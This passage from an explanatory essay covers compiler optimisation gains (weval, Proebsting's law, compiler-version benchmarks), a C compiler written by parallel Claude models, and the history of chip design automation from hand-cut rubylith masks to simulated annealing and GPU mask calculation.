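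Würthinger and colleagues compared their implementations with leading ones. Their JavaScript implementation ran at 0.83 times the speed of Google's V8, their Ruby implementation at 3.8 times the speed of JRuby, and their R implementation at 5 times the speed of GNU R. These figures compare whole systems, so they don't isolate the gain from removing interpretation. But coming within 20% of V8 is impressive for a general-purpose system, given how much work had gone into optimising V8 for one language.

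Fallin and Bernstein (2025) measure that gain in *Partial Evaluation, Whole-Program Compilation*. Their tool, weval, compiles programs before they run and works on existing interpreters with small changes. An ordinary optimiser can't unroll an interpreter's main loop, because the same code handles every instruction and the position in the interpreted program appears to be unknown. With weval, the interpreter's author adds a line that makes the tool treat each position as a separate case. The loop then unrolls into a sequence of code that follows the interpreted program.

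The first test ran a toy interpreter on a program that sums the integers from 0 to 100 million. The times are relative to that of the same program written in C.

| Version | Relative time |
| --- | --- |
| Compiled C | 1.00 |
| Interpreter | 12.69 |
| Interpreter after weval | 4.53 |
| The same, with the interpreter's registers kept out of memory | 1.01 |

The interpreter versions run on WebAssembly, a portable code format, and the C version runs directly on the processor. The full speedup is about 12.6 times, and almost no overhead remains. A good C compiler could make this program much faster still by replacing the whole loop with the formula n(n + 1)/2, so Fallin and Bernstein had to prevent that to keep the comparison meaningful. People built the optimisation that finds the formula into the C compiler, and removing an interpreter does not add it.

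Gains on real interpreters were smaller. On a standard set of benchmarks, weval made SpiderMonkey, the JavaScript engine in Firefox, run 2.17 times as fast on average and 2.93 times as fast at most. For the main Lua interpreter, the speedup averaged 1.84 times on some simple tests. In SpiderMonkey's case, weval cut the average running time by about 54%. The remaining time went on work that the program still needs after compilation, such as handling values whose types are unknown until it runs.

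When SpiderMonkey runs directly on a processor, it is 2.09 times as fast with its handwritten basic compiler as with the comparable interpreter. Weval achieves about the same relative gain without a handwritten compiler. But SpiderMonkey's handwritten optimising compiler, which uses type information gathered as the program runs, is 3.86 times as fast as the basic one. Fallin and Bernstein think weval could eventually close some of that gap.

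Code growth is also still a drawback. Compiling the benchmarks increased the WebAssembly module from 8 to 52 MiB, partly because weval compiles every function, not just those that run often.

Compile time might be a reason to return to self-application. *CompGen* (2021) notes that partial evaluation during a run can match the peak speed of a specialised compiler but takes longer to compile. The second projection reduces that time by producing a faster compiler with the same output. Fallin and Bernstein mention it as a possible direction for a version of weval that works while programs run, though they say its feasibility is unclear.

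## How much faster have better compilers made programs?

In the worked example of GCC's three-stage build, new optimisations made the compiler 3.3 times as fast. That speedup is realistic only as a total for the whole field, since 45 years of research on optimising compilers had made ordinary programs about that much faster by 2001. A new release usually makes programs a few per cent faster, though it slows some down.

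### Proebsting's law

In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting proposed, half-jokingly, that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years. This was a counterpart to Moore's law, which people often quote as a doubling of computer speed every 18 months, as Computational Complexity's *moores law of code optimization* (2015) does.

Proebsting assumed that switching on a compiler's optimisations makes a program about 4 times as fast, and that people had been working on optimisation for about 36 years. A factor of 4 is two doublings, so each doubling took 18 years, or 3.9% a year. Neither number was a careful estimate. According to *On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001), they served to produce a doubling period that looked like the one in Moore's law.

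Still, the law suggested an easy experiment, and Scott ran it on a Compaq workstation with a 600 MHz Alpha processor. Scott compiled the programs in SPEC CPU95, a standard suite for comparing computers, with optimisation switched off, and compared their speed with the best speeds Compaq had reported for a nearly identical machine. Compaq's engineers had presumably found the best settings, because the company wanted good scores.

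Eight of the programs mostly handle whole numbers and text, as compilers do. Optimisation made them 3.3 times as fast on average, ranging from 2.4 to 5.0. The other nine are scientific programs that mostly do floating-point arithmetic, which handles numbers with a fractional part. They became 8.1 times as fast on average, ranging from 3.5 to 17.3.

Scott dates optimisation research from 1955. Spread evenly over 45 years, a factor of 3.3 is 2.7% a year, or a doubling every 26 years. A factor of 8.1 is 4.8% a year, or a doubling every 15 years. (Scott rounds loosely and gives 2.8%, 4.9% and 16 years.) Two programs with ratios of about 17 raise the floating-point average. The floating-point median is 5.9, which gives a doubling about every 18 years, as Proebsting guessed.

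Scott compares these rates with 60% a year for hardware. At that pace, hardware becomes 3.3 times as fast in about two and a half years.

The baseline has some problems. Even with optimisation off, the C compiler that Scott used chose efficient instructions and tidied up short runs of them, so the factor of 3.3 probably leaves out some of the gains from better compilers. For the floating-point programs, the unoptimised runs used the GNU Fortran compiler while the optimised scores came from Compaq, so the factor of 8.1 partly reflects a difference between two compilers.

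In *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers*, Lopes and Regehr (2018) reject the method because "unoptimized" has no objective meaning. A compiler's developers decide what each of its settings does. *Performance Regression in LLVM*, a study posted on the LLVM project's forum, gives an example from Clang, the project's C and C++ compiler. Between versions 12 and 14, two test programs more than doubled in speed at the light optimisation setting, O1, but changed by less than 5% at the stronger settings, O2 and O3. Presumably the developers had moved existing optimisations into O1, and anyone using O1 as a baseline would have concluded that optimisation had become much less valuable.

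The ratio also doesn't show when optimisers achieved the gains. If they were already making programs 3 times as fast by 1980, they increased speed by only another 10% in the twenty years before Scott's test.

### Old compilers against new ones

A better test is to run the same programs on the same machine, using compilers of different ages. Lopes and Regehr point out that this is easy over a few years but difficult over decades, because every compiler has to support the same machine and the same programs. They expected the test to show a speedup of less than 4% a year.

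Kapoulkine (2022), in a blog post also titled *On Proebsting's Law*, compared LLVM 2.7 (2010) with LLVM 11 (2020) on an 8,500-line library for processing 3D models. Of twelve algorithms compiled at optimization level O2, ten ran faster with the newer compiler and two ran 4 to 5% slower. The geometric mean, the usual average for speed ratios, works out to a 13% speedup, while Proebsting's law predicts about 50%. Kapoulkine suggested changing the law to a doubling every 50 years, with the interval still growing.

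That test took an evening and covered one library, whose programmers had already tuned the code by hand, which may have left the compiler little to improve. A test of GCC gave a result much closer to Proebsting's figure. *Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (da Silva, Leite and Pereira, 2025) generated a large artificial program using rewriting rules that biologists devised to model plant growth, then compiled it with six versions of GCC. From version 5 to version 14, a span of nine years, running time at O3 fell by about 27%, so the program ran 1.37 times as fast. But this is a single program, and it is repetitive and unlike anything a person would write.

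The forum study of Clang used eight real programs from SPEC CPU 2017 and seven versions of the compiler, from 8 to 20, which cover about six years. Overall, version 20 produced code about 11% faster than version 8 did. At O3, though, version 20 gave the best result on only four of the eight programs. A Perl interpreter ran fastest when compiled with version 8, the oldest tested.

| Test | Programs | Years | Speed-up | Per year | Doubling time |
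| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proebsting's assumption | none | 36 | 4 | 3.9% | 18 years |
| Scott, integer | 8 | 45 | 3.3 | 2.7% | 26 years |
| Scott, floating-point | 9 | 45 | 8.1 | 4.8% | 15 years |
| Kapoulkine, LLVM 2.7 to 11 | 12 algorithms | 10.5 | 1.13 | 1.2% | 60 years |
| da Silva and colleagues, GCC 5 to 14 | 1 | 9 | 1.37 | 3.6% | 20 years |
| Forum study, Clang 8 to 20 | 8 | 6 | 1.11 | 1.8% | 39 years |

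The two LLVM tests probably deserve the most weight because they use real code and real changes of compiler. They suggest that better compilers have recently made programs between 1% and 2% faster each year.

A newer test is more favorable to compilers. ServeTheHome's *The Case For Compilers* compared LLVM 20 with LLVM 22, released about a year later, on SPEC CPU 2026, a suite made up mostly of new programs. Average gains on three computers ranged from 1.5% to 7.9%. It would be a mistake to extrapolate from these gains. When a new suite comes out, compiler developers start looking for improvements that help its programs, so those programs tend to speed up soon afterward. The rules allow this as long as the improvements also help other software.

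Regressions such as the Perl one persist partly because nobody is responsible for preventing them. In reply to the forum study, an LLVM developer said that volunteers do all the testing beyond a basic set of checks. Fixing a regression on one program can also slow down others. Another developer pointed out that many of the differences were under 0.5%, small enough to be caused by how the program happens to be laid out in memory.

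For self-improvement, the most relevant measurement is how much a new compiler speeds up a compiler. The forum team measured this too. Their post is terse, but they appear to have compiled the source of Clang 12 with each of the seven versions and timed the resulting compilers on a large build. The copy built by Clang 8 took 480 seconds and the copy built by Clang 20 took 472, so six years of development made the compiler's own code about 1.8% faster. Profiling feedback made the Clang 20 copy a further 15% faster, but this was a one-off gain.

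Newer compilers also do more work. In Kapoulkine's test, compiling at O2 took 0.62 seconds with LLVM 2.7 and 1.35 seconds with LLVM 11. GCC's compile time at O3 rose by about 42% between versions 5 and 14. A 1.8% gain offsets very little of that increase. On the same hardware, a programmer who keeps upgrading the compiler gets slightly faster programs but waits longer for each build, and the people who write the compiler wait longer too.

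### Why a few programs gain so much

More than half of the overall gain in the forum study came from one program, the video encoder x264, which became 58% faster. Without it, the average gain over six years would have been about 6%. ServeTheHome likewise found that most programs barely changed between LLVM 20 and LLVM 22, while one that computes on encrypted data became 63% faster on an Intel processor, 90% faster on an AMD one and 129% faster on an NVIDIA one. ServeTheHome could not tell which of the dozens of changes to LLVM was responsible. If one program in a suite of ten doubles in speed and the other nine don't change, the geometric mean rises by 7%.

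Gains are this uneven because an optimisation applies only to code with a particular structure. Vectorisation, for example, makes one instruction operate on several numbers at once. It can make a suitable loop several times as fast, but does nothing for code that branches constantly. The gain for the whole program depends on how much of its time it spends in that loop, a relationship known as Amdahl's law. If vectorisation makes a loop 3 times as fast and the program spends 90% of its time there, the whole program runs 2.5 times as fast. If the program spends 5% of its time there, it runs 3% faster.

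A compiler change can also fix a slowdown that affected only some hardware. Software for translating between human languages ran 110% faster on the NVIDIA system with LLVM 22, but not on the Intel or AMD ones. The NVIDIA system had been far behind and ended up slightly ahead of the AMD one, so ServeTheHome suspects the older compiler had been slowing that chip down.

Programmers also can't count on compilers to apply an optimisation where it would help. Kapoulkine's library includes four simple loops that look ideal for vectorisation, but Clang 11 vectorised none of them and GCC 10 vectorised only one. Lopes and Regehr explain that compilers have very little time to work on search problems that are too hard to solve exactly. Each optimisation can enable or block others, and one that helps numerical code may harm other code.

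People also write most optimisations, adding them rule by rule. A typical rule in the Go compiler replaces "x xor (x xor y)" with y. In 2018, LLVM had 30,000 lines of C++ for small rewrites like this. Lopes and Regehr propose to automate the work with a superoptimiser, a program that uses a lot of computation to search for more efficient code with the same effect. Developers would turn what it finds into general rules, add them to the compiler, and run the search again on whatever the compiler still misses.

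This is a feedback loop, and faster computers would strengthen it directly because computing time limits the search. Lopes and Regehr would repeat the cycle until the compiler performs a large fraction of the profitable rewrites that the rules can express. After that, people would have to extend the rules to cover more of what compilers do.

### What compilers leave alone

Much larger gains are often available in the same programs, but programmers have to make them. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues argue in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020) that as chips stop shrinking, improvements will have to come from software, algorithms and the organisation of hardware. The usual illustration is a program that multiplies two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. Schardl uses it in an MIT course in *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (2023), and lecture slides by FastCode (2024) give the full series of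 steps.

| Version | Time in seconds | Speed-up from this step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Python | 21,042 | |
| Java | 2,387 | 8.8 |
| C | 1,156 | 2.1 |
| Loops in a different order | 178 | 6.5 |
| Compiler optimisations switched on | 54.6 | 3.3 |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 18 |
| Parallel divide-and-conquer | 1.30 | 2.3 |
| Compiler vectorisation | 0.70 | 1.9 |
| Vector instructions written by hand | 0.39 | 1.8 |

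The last version is about 53,000 times as fast as the first. Moving from Python, which is interpreted, to compiled C accounts for a factor of 18, and the compiler's optimisations and vectorisation together account for a factor of about 6. The remaining factor of about 480 comes from programmers' changes to the C code. The split depends somewhat on the order of the steps, since a compiler may speed up code more after a programmer has rearranged it.

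Reordering the loops is a tiny edit. C stores a matrix row by row, and memory delivers neighbouring numbers together. In the simplest version of the program, which UC Riverside prints in its course slides, the innermost loop runs down a column of one matrix. Each step therefore skips a whole row of 4,096 numbers and wastes most of what memory delivers. Swapping two of the loops makes the innermost one run along a row instead, without changing the arithmetic.

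A compiler could in principle make this swap, but programmers can't rely on it to. In *Optimizing matrix multiplication*, michalpitr compiled the simple version with Clang at O3, plus settings that let it use the processor's vector instructions and reorder arithmetic. The compiled program took 480 seconds to multiply matrices of the same size. A library tuned by specialists took 2.6 seconds on the same machine, 187 times as fast.

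Changing how a program stores its data is harder still for a compiler, because other parts of the program may depend on the existing layout. Compilers also rarely replace a program's algorithm, and only in special cases that people have anticipated, such as the summing loop that C compilers can replace with a formula. Finding a better algorithm for an arbitrary program is a research problem, and a compiler has only a few seconds per file.

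Leiserson and colleagues predict that the gains from this kind of work will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic" and will run into diminishing returns. The matrix example is unusually favourable, since it starts from about the slowest reasonable program for a task that suits modern processors extremely well.

### What the speed tests miss

All these tests hold the source code fixed and measure how fast it runs. They leave out probably the largest benefit of compilers, which is letting people write in high-level languages. Without a compiler, the programmers in the matrix example would have had to write machine code, and most software would never have been worth writing.

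Optimisation is part of that benefit. High-level languages let programmers use convenient constructions that would be slow if a compiler translated them literally, and Lopes and Regehr argue that making such programs fast seems to require aggressive optimisation. For example, da Silva and colleagues tested a generated program in the language V. It ran for about 3,200 seconds when compiled with V's own compiler, which performs few optimisations, and for 270 seconds when translated into C and compiled with Clang. V's designers got this 12-fold speedup without writing an optimiser, and they can choose features for the language with less worry about slowing programs down.

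Proebsting suggested that, given the law, researchers should concentrate less on optimisation and more on programmer productivity. William Pugh, another compiler researcher whom Scott quotes, replied that nobody will give up a 3.3-fold speedup, and that optimisation research matters most where it makes high-level constructions fast enough to use. The two positions are compatible. Neither researcher offers a measurement of how much faster people write software because of better compilers, which would be difficult to measure because people with better languages also attempt different programs.

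Computational Complexity points out another omission. Some optimisations eventually move into hardware, where they count as progress in chips. Modern processors do clean up inefficient code as they run it, and a compiler that optimises badly has recently made it possible to see how much.

### A compiler written by AI models

In February 2026 Anthropic published Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, which describes how the company's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch. Sixteen copies of the model worked in parallel on shared source code, without internet access and with little supervision. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust code for just under $20,000.

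The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 kernel, the core of the operating system, for three processor families, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs, and its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, were unreliable.

Carlini did most of his work on the tests. Linux was a problem because compiling it is one giant task, so all sixteen copies of Claude kept running into the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. Carlini had GCC compile a random majority of the files and Claude's compiler the rest. If the resulting system failed, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had handled. This let different copies work on different bugs. It is a form of bootstrapping, in which the old compiler served as the standard for building the new one.

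The speed of the output was much less impressive. According to Carlini, the new compiler produces slower code with all its optimisations on than GCC does with all of its own off. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* presents its test as part of an April Fools' joke, but the measurements are detailed. It ran eight C programs from SPEC CPU 2017 on current AMD, Intel and Arm processors. Performance was on average more than 70% lower than with GCC, whose optimisation level the article doesn't give. A program that loses 70% of its performance takes 3.3 times as long to run, the same factor that Scott measured for switching off optimisation. On one program, a current Intel processor running the new compiler's code scored below the old Sun server that SPEC uses as its reference machine.

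Chips and Cheese traced much of the loss to needless movement of data. To read one array element on AMD and Intel processors, Claude's compiler produced a chain of nine instructions that sent values to memory and back. The large AMD and Intel cores could skip most of this work as they ran, so they lost only two clock cycles per access. Recent Arm cores, which are worse at skipping it, lost six or seven. Hardware designers had already made processors do some of the clean-up that a better compiler would have done.

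Other tests differ on how slow the code is. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found that a simulator compiled with Claude's C compiler ran 2.76 times slower than with GCC at O2. It ran 12% faster than with unoptimised GCC, although Carlini had said the compiler's code was generally slower than that. harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* describes a test on the database SQLite, for which mindaslab's *CCC vs GCC* (2026) reports slowdowns of 737 to 158,000 times. Needless data movement can hardly explain a factor of 158,000, so something more specific probably went wrong.

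Carlini had assigned one copy of the model to make the compiler's output faster and another to make the compiler itself faster. He also tried hard to remove the remaining limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked. The limits came from the model as much as from the method, and each advance came from a better model. Earlier Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a functioning compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Even the one-time gain from having the compiler compile itself was unavailable, because it is written in Rust and compiles only C.

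## How did computers take over the work of designing chips?

The first chip designers worked with pencils and slide rules, and technicians cut the finished patterns out of plastic film with knives. Over the next thirty years, programs took over one step after another. People still decide what a chip should do and describe it in code, but software now handles most of the steps that turn that code into a pattern a factory can print.

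### Pencils and knives

One or two engineers could design an early integrated circuit, according to the Computer History Museum's *Designing Integrated Circuits*. *Recollections of Early Chip Development at Intel* describes how Intel still did most of the job by hand in the 1970s. Engineers drew the circuit diagram. Specialists then drew the layout in pencil on large sheets of plastic, showing where every transistor and wire would go. Technicians copied each layer onto rubylith, a clear sheet covered with a thin red film, by cutting around the shapes and peeling away the unwanted film. Photographic reduction turned the sheet into a mask, the stencil a factory uses to print one layer of the chip.

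A small manual error could make a chip defective. The first version of Intel's first chip, a 64-bit memory, stored only 63 bits because someone had peeled one layer incorrectly.

Checking was just as laborious. Intel's 8086 processor had 20,000 transistors, and in 1977 two engineers each spent two weeks comparing its layout with its circuit diagram, marking every match in yellow pencil. Both found 19 of the same 20 errors, which counted as a good result. At that pace, one engineer would need about 640,000 years to check the 336 billion transistors of NVIDIA's Rubin.

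### IBM's early tools

IBM had started using computers for this kind of work much earlier. *Design Automation in IBM*, a 1981 account by Case, Correia and colleagues, dates the company's first system to 1958. That system only tracked engineering changes, but later programs drew logic diagrams and worked out the wiring between circuit cards. Early users lost some flexibility, because the programs restricted where a block could go on the page and rejected names that didn't match exactly. The computer's diagrams took several years to look as good as a draftsman's, but engineers accepted them because they were more accurate.

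From the beginning, IBM ran these programs on its existing computers to design their successors.

| Typical large computer | Logic circuits | Computers that ran the design software |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7094 II | 9,000 | 704 and 705 |
| 3033 | 90,000 | 7094 and System/360 |
| 3081 | 460,000 | System/370 |

By 1966, James Koford and colleagues at IBM could enter a circuit on a graphical display, check it for errors and convert it into mask patterns, according to the Computer History Museum's *1966*. Koford then moved to the chip company Fairchild, where a team wrote logic simulators and programs for placing and wiring gates.

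### Describing a chip in code

A design starts with a specification of what the chip should do. In 1974 the specification for an Intel watch chip was one page long, and by 2001 specifications ran to hundreds of pages. People still write them, and may also write a program that simulates the planned chip in outline to test ideas early. *EDA In IBM* (Darringer, Davidson and colleagues, 2000) reports that the team behind IBM's Power4 processor had such a model a year before the detailed design.

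Next, engineers write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the chip's storage cells should hold after each tick of its clock. In Verilog, one of the languages for this, the line

count <= count + 1

can make a stored number go up by one at every tick. Intel's engineers used to work out the individual transistors for a circuit like this. IBM had an RTL language of its own by 1973, and the industry later settled on Verilog and VHDL, which began as a US Department of Defense project. Writing RTL takes hardly any computing power, but it puts the design in a form that other programs can read, and the later steps depend on that.

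### Simulation

Before logic simulators existed, engineers checked a design by thinking it through or by building it. In 1976, Volk spent weeks working through what Intel's 8085 processor would do for each of its instructions. Other teams built a breadboard, a working copy of the chip made from off-the-shelf parts.

To check the design of the 8086, Intel tried both a breadboard and its first logic simulator, a program that calculates which signals in a circuit are 0 and which are 1. The breadboard took at least five times as many staff as the simulator, which found more problems sooner. But the lead designer found at least as many bugs using only the diagrams and a pencil.

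Logic simulators treat transistors as simple switches. To find out how quickly a real circuit switches, engineers use a circuit simulator, which calculates voltages and currents. The best known is SPICE, which Larry Nagel and Donald Pederson described in a 1973 memo at the University of California, Berkeley. Circuit simulators set up equations for the whole circuit, solve them together, move forward a tiny step in time and solve them again.

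Circuit simulation takes a lot of computing. In the mid-1970s, Intel's engineers could simulate only about 5 to 20 transistors at a time, and their computer sometimes crashed every 15 minutes, which wiped out the run. As chips grew, SPICE became too slow to check how whole digital circuits behaved, according to Electronic Design's *From CAD To CAE To EDA, Design Tools Have Wrestled With Complexity*. Circuit simulation remained useful for small parts where exact voltages matter.

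Even a fast logic simulator can't test every case. A circuit with n inputs and m independent storage cells has at least 2^(n+m) combinations to test. If n + m is 100, a computer testing a billion combinations per second would need about 40 trillion years. Engineers therefore test a tiny fraction of the combinations, and more computing power lets them test a larger one.

IBM's 3081 was the first product to rely on simulation to check its logic, and simulation found 84% of the logic errors before anyone built the hardware. By 2000 the standard was to find more than 96%, Darringer and colleagues report. By then the amount of testing had also grown enormously. A software model of a multiprocessor computer ran at 0.5 clock cycles per second on a mainframe, and at 250 to 1,000 on a machine IBM had built for simulation. IBM also spread tests over hundreds or thousands of workstations, which together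 could simulate a billion cycles of a large system in a weekend, as many as a 1-gigahertz processor runs in one second.

### Logic synthesis

Logic synthesis turns RTL code into a network of logic gates, much as a compiler turns source code into machine code. Engineers used to do this by hand. A synthesis program starts with a simple translation and then looks for local improvements. For example, it can replace

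(a AND b) OR (a AND c)

with

a AND (b OR c)

which gives the same output with two gates instead of three. It then picks gates from the set that the factory offers and keeps adjusting the network until it is fast enough. Computing power goes into trying these changes and recalculating the delays.

Earlier programs at IBM had tried to minimise circuits of a standard form, and their running time could grow exponentially. The team that started IBM's Logic Synthesis System in 1979 realised that its circuits only had to meet the same requirements for speed, size and ease of testing as engineers' designs, which weren't optimal either. IBM first used the system on production chips in 1982. Later in the decade, Cadence and Synopsys sold other companies synthesis programs that built on university research.

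A trivial change to the code could make synthesis produce a completely different network, wasting the work done on later steps. IBM's next system protected the parts that hadn't changed. Darringer and colleagues say that synthesis made designers more productive, but give no figure.

### Placing the gates

The next steps produce the layout, which has to obey the factory's design rules, such as the minimum width of a wire. The first chip designers worked alongside the people who ran the factory. In a 1979 textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox simplified the rules by giving dimensions as multiples of a single length, λ. A wire that had to be 3λ wide was 6 micrometres wide in a factory where λ was 2 micrometres, and 3 micrometres wide where λ was 1 micrometre. Designers could therefore send the same layout to different factories and shrink it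 as the factories improved.

This let people who had never worked in a chip factory design chips. From 1980, a service called MOSIS also made it affordable for universities to have their chips manufactured by putting many customers' designs on one silicon wafer.

Placement means deciding where each gate goes. A good placement keeps wires short, because signals take longer to travel along long ones. Layout specialists once did this on paper, but Electronics World's *Computer Designed PC Boards* (1969) already describes programs that arranged the parts of circuit boards to keep the connections as short as possible.

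The main difficulty is the number of possible arrangements. There are n! ways to put n gates into n slots. A computer that checked a billion arrangements per second would take 74 days to check them all for 18 gates and almost four years for 19. In a year, a computer a million times as fast could check every arrangement of at most 23 gates.

Cleverer exact methods do better than this, but probably not by enough. Case and colleagues note that placement is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a family of problems that no known exact method is guaranteed to solve in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Placement programs therefore look for a good arrangement instead of the best one.

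Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, describe a famous method for placing components on a chip, which they tested at IBM. In ordinary annealing, a molten material cools slowly enough for its atoms to settle into an orderly crystal. If it cools too quickly, the atoms get stuck in a disorderly arrangement. A placement program can similarly get stuck in a poor layout.

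Suppose four blocks of gates, A, B, C and D, go into a row of four slots. An input pin is one step to the left of the row, and an output pin is one step to the right. Three wires join A to B, and three join C to D. One wire joins A to the input pin, and one joins D to the output pin. Each wire uses one unit of length for every step it spans.

In the order C D A B, the total wire length is 12. The wires between A and B, the wires between C and D, the wire from A to the input pin and the wire from D to the output pin take up three units each. If the program can swap any two blocks, it has six possible swaps, but they raise the total to 13, 13, 16, 16, 16 and 18, so a program that accepts only improvements would stop here.

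The best order is A B C D, with a length of 8. Reaching it from C D A B takes only two swaps, but the first increases the length to 16. Swapping A and C gives A D C B, and swapping B and D then gives A B C D.

Simulated annealing gets past this obstacle by sometimes accepting a worse arrangement. At each step, the program picks a swap at random and calculates Δ, the change in length. If Δ is zero or negative, it makes the swap. If Δ is positive, it makes the swap with probability

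e^(−Δ/T)

where T is the "temperature", a number that starts high and gradually falls. The table shows what happens in the example if T stays fixed.

| T | Chance of accepting the swap that adds 4 | Long-run share of time in the best order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 67% | 8% |
| 2 | 14% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 78% |

At a high temperature, the program moves freely between orders, so it can reach the best one but soon leaves it. At a low temperature, it would mostly stay in the best order, but if it starts at C D A B, it will probably take thousands of attempts to leave that order. Starting hot and cooling slowly gives the program time to find a good region and then settle there.

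Kirkpatrick and colleagues used annealing to arrange 98 chips on a shared ceramic base in the IBM 3081. They tried to minimize the estimated wire length plus a penalty for crowding too many wires into one area. After 250,000 attempted swaps, the wires were about 10% shorter than in the engineers' original placement, and the worst crowding was about 30% lower. In another test, they divided a processor with 5,000 gates between two chips. The chips needed about 700 pins each when only improvements were accepted, but 353 and 321 with annealing.

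More computing power lets an annealing program cool more slowly, handle more parts or use a more realistic measure of how good a design is. The computation needed seems to grow in proportion to the number of parts, or to a small power of it. Even if it grows with the square, a computer a million times as fast could handle a thousand times as many parts. But for a design of a given size, more computing power eventually stops improving the result. Kirkpatrick and colleagues expected the problem of dividing a circuit to have many near-optimal solutions, so they saw little point in searching for the best one.

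Placement programs for today's large chips mostly use other approximations, such as letting the components' positions vary continuously and adjusting them all together. Researchers have also trained AI models for the task.

### Routing the wires

Layout specialists used to do routing by hand, drawing a path for each wire. One basic method that programs use, maze running, marks the free squares next to one end of the wire, then the free squares next to those, and so on until it reaches the other end. This finds a shortest path if any path exists. But each finished wire is an obstacle for later ones, and the last few may have no path left. Programs therefore usually assign wires to broad regions first to spread them out, then choose exact paths.

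By 1981 IBM's programs could place and wire a chip with hundreds of circuits in one to two hours of mainframe time. On more than 90% of chips they completed 96% of the connections, and people finished the rest.

*Optimization by Simulated Annealing* also tests routing on the 3081's chips. All the methods tried reduced the peak number of wires on a link by more than 45% compared with random routes, and the best form of annealing reduced it by 57%. *Global Wiring by Simulated Annealing* (1983) reports that annealing beat conventional methods on realistic designs too, and uses annealing's results as a standard for judging simpler methods.

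### Timing and power

Once the lengths of the wires are known, a program can calculate whether signals will arrive on time. For most of the 8085, Intel's engineers used a paper table of transistor delays and guessed the lengths of the wires. At IBM, an early program counted the gates along a path. A later one added up the delays on every path, but few people used it because it took so long and printed so much. A signal that passes through 30 stages, with two routes through each, has more than a billion possible paths.

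For the 3081, IBM developed static timing analysis, which avoids listing paths. The program goes through the gates in order and records only the latest time each signal can arrive. For each gate, this is the latest arrival among its inputs plus the gate's own delay. The 30-stage example takes only a few calculations per stage. Running the old program on a faster computer would not have helped for long, because each extra stage doubles the number of paths.

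On a 1-gigahertz chip, a signal typically has 1 nanosecond to get from one storage cell to the next. If it takes 1.1 nanoseconds, the design needs faster gates or shorter wires. But moving gates to shorten one wire can lengthen others. IBM later combined synthesis, placement and timing analysis so that programs could refine them together.

Other programs estimate how much power each part of the chip uses and where the supply voltage drops when many transistors switch at once. They also check whether a signal on one wire disturbs neighbouring wires, which engineers could previously check only in small sections, using a circuit simulator. These programs need a lot of computation because they model the electrical behaviour of huge numbers of wires and transistors.

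### Formal checks and tape-out

Equivalence checking can prove that the gates do exactly what the RTL code describes. A checker searches for an input that makes the two versions give different outputs, and if it can show that there is none, the versions match. The calculations can become too large to manage, so checkers split a circuit into segments and compare them one at a time. IBM began using such a checker in production in 1982. For large designs like the 3081, it meant that engineers could check what the gates computed by simulating the RTL instead of the gates, which was much faster.

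The proof doesn't show that the RTL describes what people wanted. Model checking, which IBM was using on products by 1995, helps by proving specific properties, for example that two parts of a chip never send data over the same wires at once.

Other programs check that the layout matches the circuit and follows the design rules. Before Intel's engineers had a program to check the rules, they looked for violations by sliding a sheet of plastic with concentric squares over every contact on the drawing. Intel got its first program for comparing a layout with its circuit diagram a few months after two engineers had made that comparison by hand for the 8086.

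When the design passes, the company sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out. Fixing mistakes after that is expensive because nobody can economically repair the wiring inside a finished chip.

### Calculating the masks

In the rubylith days, the mask was a reduced copy of the layout. That no longer works for advanced chips, whose features are so small that light spreads as it passes the mask and blurs the pattern. Corners come out rounded, and lines come out too short. Programs compensate by distorting the mask. They simulate what a mask would print, compare the result with the intended layout, shift the edges of the shapes and try again.

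NVIDIA, which sells hardware and software for calculating the masks used to print chips, says this calculation takes more computing than any other job in chip design and manufacturing. By its figures, a typical set of masks for one chip can take 30 million or more hours on CPUs (general-purpose processors), or about 3,400 years on a single CPU.

NVIDIA also says that 350 systems built around its graphics processors (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, can replace 40,000 CPU systems. When it launched the software, it claimed a speed-up of up to 40 times, according to Data Center Dynamics' *TSMC and Synopsys use Nvidia cuLitho in chip production*. The gain that NVIDIA reported in 2026 from TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, was much smaller, at 20–50% in cost effectiveness or cycle time. This is probably partly because a GPU system costs far more than a CPU system, so cutting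 the number of machines doesn't cut the cost by as much. Amdahl's law may also play a part, since the part of a job that isn't sped up limits the total gain. If half of a job became 40 times as fast, the whole job would take 49% less time.

Faster computers also make new calculations practical. Inverse lithography works backwards from the pattern to be printed to a mask that would produce it. Researchers have described the idea for two decades, but doing it accurately for a whole chip took too long.

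### From one generation to the next

TSMC manufactures NVIDIA's GPUs and now uses them to calculate masks for later chips. TVBS News reports that TSMC is also adopting the GPUs for chemistry simulations, which run 50 times faster on average.

Decades earlier, IBM was already using its existing computers to help design new ones. Kirkpatrick and colleagues used a 3033, the computer from the previous generation, to work out a new arrangement of the 3081's chips in 12 minutes. In the 1990s IBM simulated its new PowerPC processors on workstations that used earlier processors of the same family.

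Chips helped by becoming cheaper as well as faster. According to Electronic Design, engineers around 1980 who shared an IBM mainframe with the rest of their company could get no work done in the last two weeks of a quarter, because the finance staff were using it to close the books. Workstations built with cheaper chips gave engineers their own computers.

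## Why did chips become harder to design faster than the tools improved?

By the mid-1990s, software handled most of the steps between a chip's description in code and its masks, and each engineer could design more transistors every year. But the number of transistors a factory could put on a chip rose faster. Engineers call this difference the design productivity gap.

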